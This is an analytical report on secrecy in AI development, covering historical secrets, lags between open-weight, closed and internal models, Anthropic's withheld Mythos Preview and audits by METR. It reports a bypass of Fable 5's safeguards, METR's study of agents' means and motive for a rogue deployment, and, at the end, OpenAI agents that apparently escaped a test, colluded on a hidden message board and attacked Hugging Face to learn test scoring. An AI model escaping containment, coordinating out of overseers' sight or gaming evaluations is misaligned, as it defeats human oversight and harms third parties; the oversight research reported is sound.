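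| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Practical public-key encryption, now known as RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Simple method for agreeing on a key | By August 1976 | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 years |

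Williamson thought of the method for agreeing on a key well before he wrote it up, so that secret lasted longer than the table shows. Differential cryptanalysis may have stayed secret because few academics in the 1970s were trying to break the kind of cipher it attacks. By contrast, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published the idea of public-key cryptography, were working on much the same practical problem as Ellis.

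GCHQ's work also suffered from a lack of outside criticism. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory". He couldn't prove that the method he had invented was secure, and regretted that he didn't have the background to follow relevant published research. He asked his readers to look for a flaw, but only people with access to classified papers could reply. Academics later tested the same ideas at length and proposed a class of methods that GCHQ hadn't thought of, although these turned out to be weak.

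The insiders also misjudged the outsiders. In July 1976 Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from America's National Security Agency (NSA), they had a working method within about a month. In 1979 an NSA mathematician feared that better commercial encryption would make the agency's work harder and that its technical advantage would erode. Bomgardner concludes that the NSA continued to do its job successfully, while the public gained secure banking and shopping. That seems broadly right, but this is the agency's own assessment, and any intelligence the NSA lost may still be classified.

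Hiding differential cryptanalysis had a clearer benefit and drawback. After talks with the NSA, IBM published DES in full but withheld the reasons for its design, because they would have revealed the technique and weakened America's advantage in cryptography. Many people suspected that the designers were hiding a deliberate weakness, but the unexplained design choices actually protected DES against the technique. Meanwhile, other designers did not know to defend their ciphers against it. When researchers openly developed the technique, one of the first ciphers they attacked was FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT had proposed.

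### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the Sputnik satellite. American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, as David (2020) recounts. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then boasted of a missile force he didn't have. American agencies had very little evidence from which to forecast the size of the Soviet force, and their 1960 forecasts differed widely. The forecasts below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the later figures come from intelligence estimates that the State Department has since published.

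| Soviet missiles ready on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimate of launchers | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

Even the lowest forecast was much too high. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger American missile programme, gave the highest. The danger went beyond wasted money. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* warned that a large Soviet programme could, by about mid-1961, threaten to destroy most of America's bomber bases in an opening attack. A government that believes this has a reason to launch its bombers early in a crisis.

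Secrecy in both countries made the error worse. The Soviets concealed how few missiles they had. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, President Eisenhower knew from U-2 spy planes and other intelligence that Khrushchev was lying, but he refused for security reasons to show his critics the evidence, and they didn't believe his reassurances. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) conceded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis, but put most of the blame on the impression that Soviet tests and space flights had made.

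Photographs from aircraft and the new Corona satellites eventually settled the question of the missile gap. In mid-1961, estimates of the Soviet force still ranged from "a few" missiles to 125, according to a State Department record. By September, analysts had cut the figure sharply because of new evidence (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

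By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, won the election and sped up work on two new types of American missile. Even after the estimates were corrected, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although its leaders knew they were well ahead. The false estimates helped to start the build-up, but they can't explain why it continued. Khrushchev's bluff still backfired, because it provoked a richer rival into widening its existing lead.

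Revealing a weakness that a rival has hidden may provoke it to do something rash. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, publicly declared that American nuclear forces were stronger than the Soviet Union's. Some historians think the humiliation encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

### Applying these cases to AI

The 1939 campaign resembles today's situation more closely than the Manhattan Project does. Competing laboratories had to withhold results without a government to enforce the agreement, and the French worried about credit and funding as a company might worry about customers and investors. The scheme succeeded a year later largely because a few journal editors controlled what physicists could publish. AI companies, however, can announce results on their own websites, and their employees can take what they know to a competitor.

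Imitation is also likely to be faster. Rival AI companies have similar staff and equipment, and can study each other's public models. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability within months. A secret kept as long as GCHQ's shortest well-dated one, a little over three years, would therefore last through several generations of models. The graphite case suggests that materials can matter more than information. A developer that learns of a breakthrough but can't get enough advanced chips is in roughly Germany's position, whereas one with plenty of chips may need only the hint.

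The cryptography table includes only secrets that ended, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. GCHQ's discovery is known because academics repeated it and the agency eventually claimed priority. If an agency found something in 1974 that nobody has rediscovered, it isn't in the table. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it clearly has no further benefit, so historians hear least about the secrets that are still useful. The record of secrecy's harms is also incomplete, because secrecy can hide accidents and bad decisions as effectively as it hides discoveries.

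Unlike most of these secrets, AI models may also be dangerous to the people keeping them. A deciphered message can't harm the codebreaker, and a concealed missile doesn't act on its own. But a company that uses a hidden model for its own research may be exposing itself and everyone else to a fault it hasn't found. The calculations about the atmosphere and Castle Bravo are closer comparisons, because a few insiders had to judge a risk to people who didn't know it existed. Those insiders made their judgement before a particular test, whereas a company that runs an internal model continuously has to keep judging the risk correctly.

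## Measurements: how long secrets last and how far internal models run ahead

Historians can tell how long a few old secrets lasted because governments eventually opened their files. AI companies' files are still closed, but researchers have measured how quickly a capability spreads after a company starts selling it. There is also some evidence of how long companies have a capability before they sell it.

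### How far behind open-weight models are

Most leading models are closed, meaning they run on the developer's computers and customers use them over the internet. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so the time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a convenient measure of how quickly capabilities spread.

The latest overall estimate is that open-weight models trail public closed models by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. On December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to score at least that high, had done so 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone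 releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The result depends a good deal on the index. By Raschka's calculation, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025. The same method gives only 34 days with scores from the research group Epoch AI, because R1 scored above OpenAI's o1-preview but below the full o1, which came out in December 2024. The 34 days therefore count only the time since a better closed model came out, even though R1 hadn't matched it, so the method can make an open-weight model look closer to closed models than it is.

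Old tests cause a different problem, since models from several generations may all score near the maximum. The research firm SemiAnalysis adjusts for this by scoring each model against the best result of its era. By that measure, DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Epoch AI's main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many standard tests into a single score. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 ECI points. By May 2026 its estimate for the period since January was four months, or 8 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by fitting a curve to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

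Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months. AISI tested the previous GLM version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks, where it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the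 simulated network as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

Model rankings can differ considerably between tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known software flaws, but trailed both on a test of exploiting them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

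Developers can also train towards public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. The private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle work that nobody has prepared them for. Published scores may also omit capabilities that a company blocks. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their fallbacks switched on, so at least some of those results reflect what customers get rather than the most the models can do.

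AISI measured the longer lag in hacking, six to ten months, through most of 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. That decision can't explain the lag, so the lag doesn't show that withholding dangerous skills works. Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made limits on access largely pointless. This is an overstatement, because a few months is enough time to repair a lot of software, although it is too short for a company to count on keeping a capability scarce.

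AI is also directly shortening how long some secrets last. When a software company publishes the code for a security fix, it reveals where the flaw was. Companies used to have some time to deliver the update before attackers worked out how to exploit the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

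### How capabilities get from one developer to another

We can't tell from any of these lags how the second developer caught up. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and showed that a model could do much better on hard problems if it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI didn't publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it released R1 with its weights and a description of its training.

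This looks like imitation after an announcement, but DeepSeek had already published research on training models to solve mathematical problems by trial and error, so it might have developed such a model anyway. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that OpenAI suggested a third explanation, that DeepSeek had distilled o1 by training R1 on its answers. All three explanations could be partly true. Ten weeks seems short for a project that began only after the announcement, which is some evidence that DeepSeek had a head start.

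Hiding o1's test scores wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, because anyone with a subscription could see how well it worked. The table gives a rough judgement for each of the main routes.

| Route | What the second developer needs | Would hiding test results slow it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Its own researchers and chips | No | Limits on chips |
| Imitation after an announcement | Evidence that something is possible | Yes, until the model goes on sale | Keeping the model internal |
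| Training on a rival's outputs | Access to the rival's model | Hardly | Blocking suspicious bulk use |
| Staff moves | What employees remember | No | Telling fewer employees |
| Theft | Files or internal messages | Hardly | Better security |

Distillation and theft depend mainly on how well a company guards its weights, methods and customer accounts. Test results have a small effect because they help a rival decide which model to target.

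Several leaks are on the public record. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The break-in to OpenAI's internal communications happened the same year. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. None of these is a known case of a foreign state stealing a leading company's best weights. But a spy agency that had done so would be unlikely to disclose it, so the public record is a poor guide to how common theft is.

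Selling access to a model also puts its secrets at risk. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it questions. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting weights, told the publication that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its secrets. Keeping a model inside the company avoids much of this danger, even if the company publishes the model's scores.

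Hiding test results mainly slows imitation, and only until the model is released. If a company sells a model four months after building it, hiding the results can delay imitators by at most four months. The gap between building and release therefore limits this delay, unless the company never releases the model.

### The internal-public gap

The best recent evidence on the gap between internal and public models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a chart of Anthropic's models. Brinton estimated from the chart that the internal models were about 5 index points ahead on average, a little more than half the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in Epoch's data.

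To convert points into months, we need to know how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. A gap of 5 points is then

5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.3 months.

Anthropic may be moving faster than that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast with other developers' models included. At 1.9 times Epoch's rate, scores would rise by 26.6 points a year, and the same 5 points would take 2.3 months. The table also shows the reverse conversion, from months to points, for a company that always releases its models four months after building them.

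| Rate of progress | Months needed to gain 5 points | Points gained in 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.3 | 8.9 |

These figures are rough. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index and includes some internal tests, so a point on its scale may not equal a point on Epoch's. The 1.9 is also a change from Anthropic's own earlier pace, which may not have been 14 points a year. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so outsiders have only a limited check on the internal scores.

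Even on a single index, using a long-run average to convert points into months can mislead. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models would equal nearly seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four. One reason is that progress is uneven. The record on Epoch AI's index rose about 8 points in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026. At that pace, Anthropic's 5 points would equal about three months of progress.

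Kokotajlo's guess in April 2025 was three to nine months. An estimate of 4.3 months is towards the low end of his range, and 2.3 months is below it. At 14 points a year, his range equalled 3.5 to 10.5 points, so a gap of 5 points would have fitted his guess when he made it. The same gap now takes less time to cover, so an estimate below his range doesn't necessarily mean companies have become more open.

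There is no comparable average for other companies, but the dates of a few models give some idea:

- OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.
- OpenAI announced results for its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released o3 on April 16, 2025, according to the dates in Epoch AI's database. That is almost four months, not counting any time OpenAI had the model before the announcement.
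- Anthropic let staff at large use an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Fable 5, its first model of that level for general use, came out on June 9, three and a half months later.

These delays can be measured only for models that were eventually released, so the sample is misleading in the same way as the table of cryptographic secrets. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models in-house, as some of their employees have discussed, the typical delay among released models could stay at four months while the gap between internal and public models grew much wider.

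The gap can also widen if progress speeds up while a company's release schedule stays the same. In the table, a four-month delay hides 4.7 points of progress at the slower rate and 8.9, almost twice as much, at the faster one. The larger figure roughly equals the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

The length of the tasks that models can complete shows the same effect. Mozilla found that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. With a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model. If the length doubled twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the closed model's tasks would be three times as long, a change that measuring only the lag in months would miss.

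An outsider who relies on downloadable models is behind by the open-weight lag plus the internal-public gap. Adding Raschka's 93 days to the 2.3 to 4.3 months estimated for Anthropic gives a total of roughly five to seven and a half months. This total combines figures from two different indexes. Raschka also compared only public models, and the developers of open-weight models presumably have unreleased models too, so the gap between the companies may be shorter. The total is still the relevant figure for anyone who depends on the models those developers publish, including most academics and many people who defend computer networks.

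## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced while the model was withheld

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model with exceptional hacking skills and wouldn't release it to the public. It gave the model only to selected organisations. Within three months, the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's next models and to a new one from OpenAI.

### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

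Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. News of the model leaked in March, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium*. Anthropic announced it on April 7 and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

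Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three examples, all of which developers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The second was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of a computer.

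For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. This let the company advertise a general skill at finding flaws without telling attackers where to look. Once developers fix a flaw, Anthropic can release the description and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the description in April, but until then readers have to take the company's word that the flaw is real.

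| Information | What Anthropic published | What it withheld | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its existence and test results | Weights and general access | Attackers could use the model |
| Software flaws | Three examples, and hashes of many others | Details of flaws without a fix | Attackers could exploit them |
| Training methods | A general outline | The research behind the jump in capability | The research was sensitive |
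| Safety evidence | Alignment tests and a risk assessment | Some passages of the risk assessment | Misuse and commercial sensitivity |

The model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks worried Anthropic most, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. In one test, models received a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and had to use them to run their own code. Mythos Preview exploited four flaws, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out some of Firefox's normal defences, so a success wasn't a complete attack on an ordinary user's browser. The two models were closer on a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, where Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 67%.

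Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model. The company judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and chose to restrict access mainly because of the danger of more cyberattacks.

Outsiders had the most trouble checking Anthropic's claim that human researchers had made the important advances behind the model without much help from AI. The system card showed that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the turning point, which could have meant that AI was already speeding up AI research dramatically. Anthropic called the human origin of the advances its most direct evidence against this, but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", and it wouldn't describe the advances. Outside reviewers received more detail, but everyone else had to trust the company on a question that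 mattered much more than the exact test scores.

### What the defenders found and fixed

Anthropic started Glasswing with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Google, a frontier developer and one of Anthropic's main competitors, could therefore use Mythos Preview, though only for cybersecurity, while the public couldn't. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. On June 2 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

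By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

It published more detail about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious, so the model often overrated the severity of the real flaws it found.

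Repairs were much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on November 2. The later figures cover flaws that any Claude model found.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
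| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a known fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic probably doesn't know about some fixes, because developers don't always announce them. Even so, some developers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Secrecy about an unfixed flaw protects users only until someone else finds it. VulnCheck, a security company, identified 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Others, possibly including attackers, can evidently find some of the same flaws. At the time, Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to developers, though many of the rest might have been false alarms.

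Companies using a public model sometimes made faster progress. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report and write a fix. The shortage of people to fix flaws therefore limited what defenders could gain from having a stronger model before everyone else.

### Fable 5 and the Commerce Department's order

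On June 2 Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Either the safeguards had been almost ready on June 2, or Anthropic had settled for less than it had said it needed. Anthropic said it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. It had also made Fable 5's filters strict enough to block many harmless requests, so that dangerous ones were less likely to get through.

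At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone.

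In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the public couldn't read the order until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

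The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including several of its own older ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested.

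The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after cutting it off. It had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Anthropic also promised to disclose more to the government in confidence, by giving it earlier access to important new models and their safeguards and quickly reporting significant ways around those safeguards.

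### The restriction on GPT-5.6

While the order was still in force, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

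OpenAI complied on June 26 by offering a preview to about 20 government-approved companies. The restriction was officially a request, but Tom's Hardware cited sources who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, then ran more tests. On July 7 a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI set it for July 9, about two weeks after the restricted preview began.

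The two restrictions differed in scope and legal force. Anthropic had to withdraw a model that the public was already using, whereas OpenAI delayed one that few people had tried. The order against Anthropic also covered some of the company's employees, so its terms restricted internal use, which most delays to public release do not.

### How long Anthropic was ahead

Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 just over three weeks later, 80 days after the April announcement of Mythos Preview and about four months after Anthropic's staff began using it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described the strongest version of GPT-5.6 as comparable to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The comparison is a general judgement and did not come from a shared hacking test, so it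 gives only a rough idea of when OpenAI caught up.

Open-weight models were probably further behind. AISI's estimate of four to seven months, counted from April 7, would put a downloadable equivalent between early August and early November. Epoch AI's October report on GLM-5.3 and Firefox is roughly consistent with this range. Defenders therefore had a few months to repair the most important software, but not enough time to clear the backlog.

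Nobody has shown that the announcement sped up a rival. Eighty days is a short time to build a frontier model, so OpenAI had probably started work on GPT-5.6 before April. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning, which other developers were already trying to improve, so the announcement gave them little information about how to reproduce that ability. The announcement may have convinced some of them to focus more on hacking, but this would be hard to see from outside.

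The evidence that defenders sped up is clearer. A month and a half after the announcement, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, one of its partners, contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic also said that Glasswing had prompted organisations without access to check their own software with public models. If that is right, the announcement helped people who never used Mythos Preview.

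Governments also paid attention to the announcement, which helped restart talks between Washington and Beijing. In June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, thought that Mythos had "galvanized the national security community" but that the government's response had been an improvised "pickup game" that left it and the companies with little trust in each other.

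### Advertising, state control and internal use

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that letting anyone with a credit card use it would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that some saw the episode as a "major publicity stunt". It added that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and that AI companies have long included both people with commercial motives and people who sincerely fear catastrophe.

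The capability was real, though the announcement was surely also good publicity. In an evaluation reposted by OODA Loop, AISI found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the institute told it to attack and gave it network access. Mozilla's repairs and the independent reviews of open-source flaws are further evidence. Two academic benchmarks also ranked Mythos Preview first, but they are somewhat less independent because Anthropic had supported their development.

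It is harder to say whether the announcement led to state control. Fortune (2026) reported that the hacking abilities of Mythos and an OpenAI model had caused concern in Washington. But the order against Anthropic followed both the announcement and the discovery of a way around the safeguards of a model it had released. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI faced a restriction without having made a similar announcement. US officials knew about Mythos Preview's abilities from private discussions with Anthropic, so keeping them secret from the public wouldn't have stopped officials from acting.

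RUSI warned that American state control had shown allied countries how they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. It expected this to encourage allies to build their own models and to lead other countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. American restrictions could therefore increase demand for models that the United States can't switch off.

Another danger is that the government becomes a privileged user. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports in June that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. Goldstein didn't say which models they were using. But if a company withholds a model from the public and lets an intelligence agency use it, a smaller number of attackers can still use the model's hacking skills.

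Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview internally. In a staff survey, technical employees estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, partly because researchers still needed computing power to test their ideas. It was also less confident that Mythos Preview couldn't automate AI research than it had been about any earlier model. The AI Futures Project's post on delayed release, which gives its author's personal views, tentatively favours releasing Mythos Preview soon after training. It goes further for models nearly able to automate AI research, which it says companies should release publicly before using them for that research.

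Some outsiders studied Mythos Preview's research skills, including METR and Epoch AI, which tested it before the announcement. In another outside test, it rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same insights. But Anthropic chose who could run such tests, and its Glasswing partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check how the model worked alongside staff in an AI laboratory, which was how Anthropic was using it.

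### Separating the announcement from the withholding

Anthropic announced a capability, withheld the model from the public and gave it to defenders at the same time, so we can't tell from the results how much each step contributed. Mozilla could have used Mythos Preview to find flaws without a public announcement, while organisations that checked their software with older models needed the announcement but not the new model. Anthropic might have given its partners access quietly, but about 50 organisations would have had to keep the secret, and the model's existence had already leaked before the announcement.

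No one is known to have released a comparable model immediately and without strong safeguards, so we can't count the attacks that Anthropic prevented. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were released with safeguards, after defenders had had months of warning, so we can't infer much from them about what an unrestricted release in April would have done. We also have no example of complete secrecy for comparison. If another company had a similar model in early 2026 and told nobody, outsiders wouldn't know whether it had used the model safely, lost the weights to a spy, or found the same flaws and left them open.

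## What outside investigators found inside AI companies

Several AI companies let in outside investigators during 2026, mostly from METR. The investigators found things that the companies' staff had missed or hadn't told the public, as we would expect if secrecy keeps out useful scrutiny. But the companies usually kept the right to decide how much of the evidence everyone else could see.

### Anthropic's February risk report

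In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument using non-public material from the company and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but the public could hardly have caught it because they saw only a summary of the survey.

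METR's other main objection didn't depend on special access. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up dangerously before reaching that point. Any careful reader of the public report could have pointed this out. The review was therefore useful partly because experts read the argument closely and partly because they could see the data.

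METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That absence would mean very little for a model that a company uses only internally.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The review was also late, because by the time METR published it on May 8, Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for more than two months.

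### A pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered whole companies rather than a single model or document. Four companies took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They let METR use the strongest models they had in-house and read the raw reasoning those models write before they answer. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored their models and how fast those models were improving. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published the results in May.

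METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one that would hold up well against serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

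No company had the right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. Still, METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies firmly to account. A company could have withdrawn partway through without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether another company started and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

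METR said it made some of these choices because it needed good working relationships with the companies. A reader commented on the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR reports that two shorter, narrower exercises also found new weaknesses. One of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. This suggests that one or two skilled people can find new weaknesses in less than a month, even at companies with large safety teams.

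### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its models were responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers.

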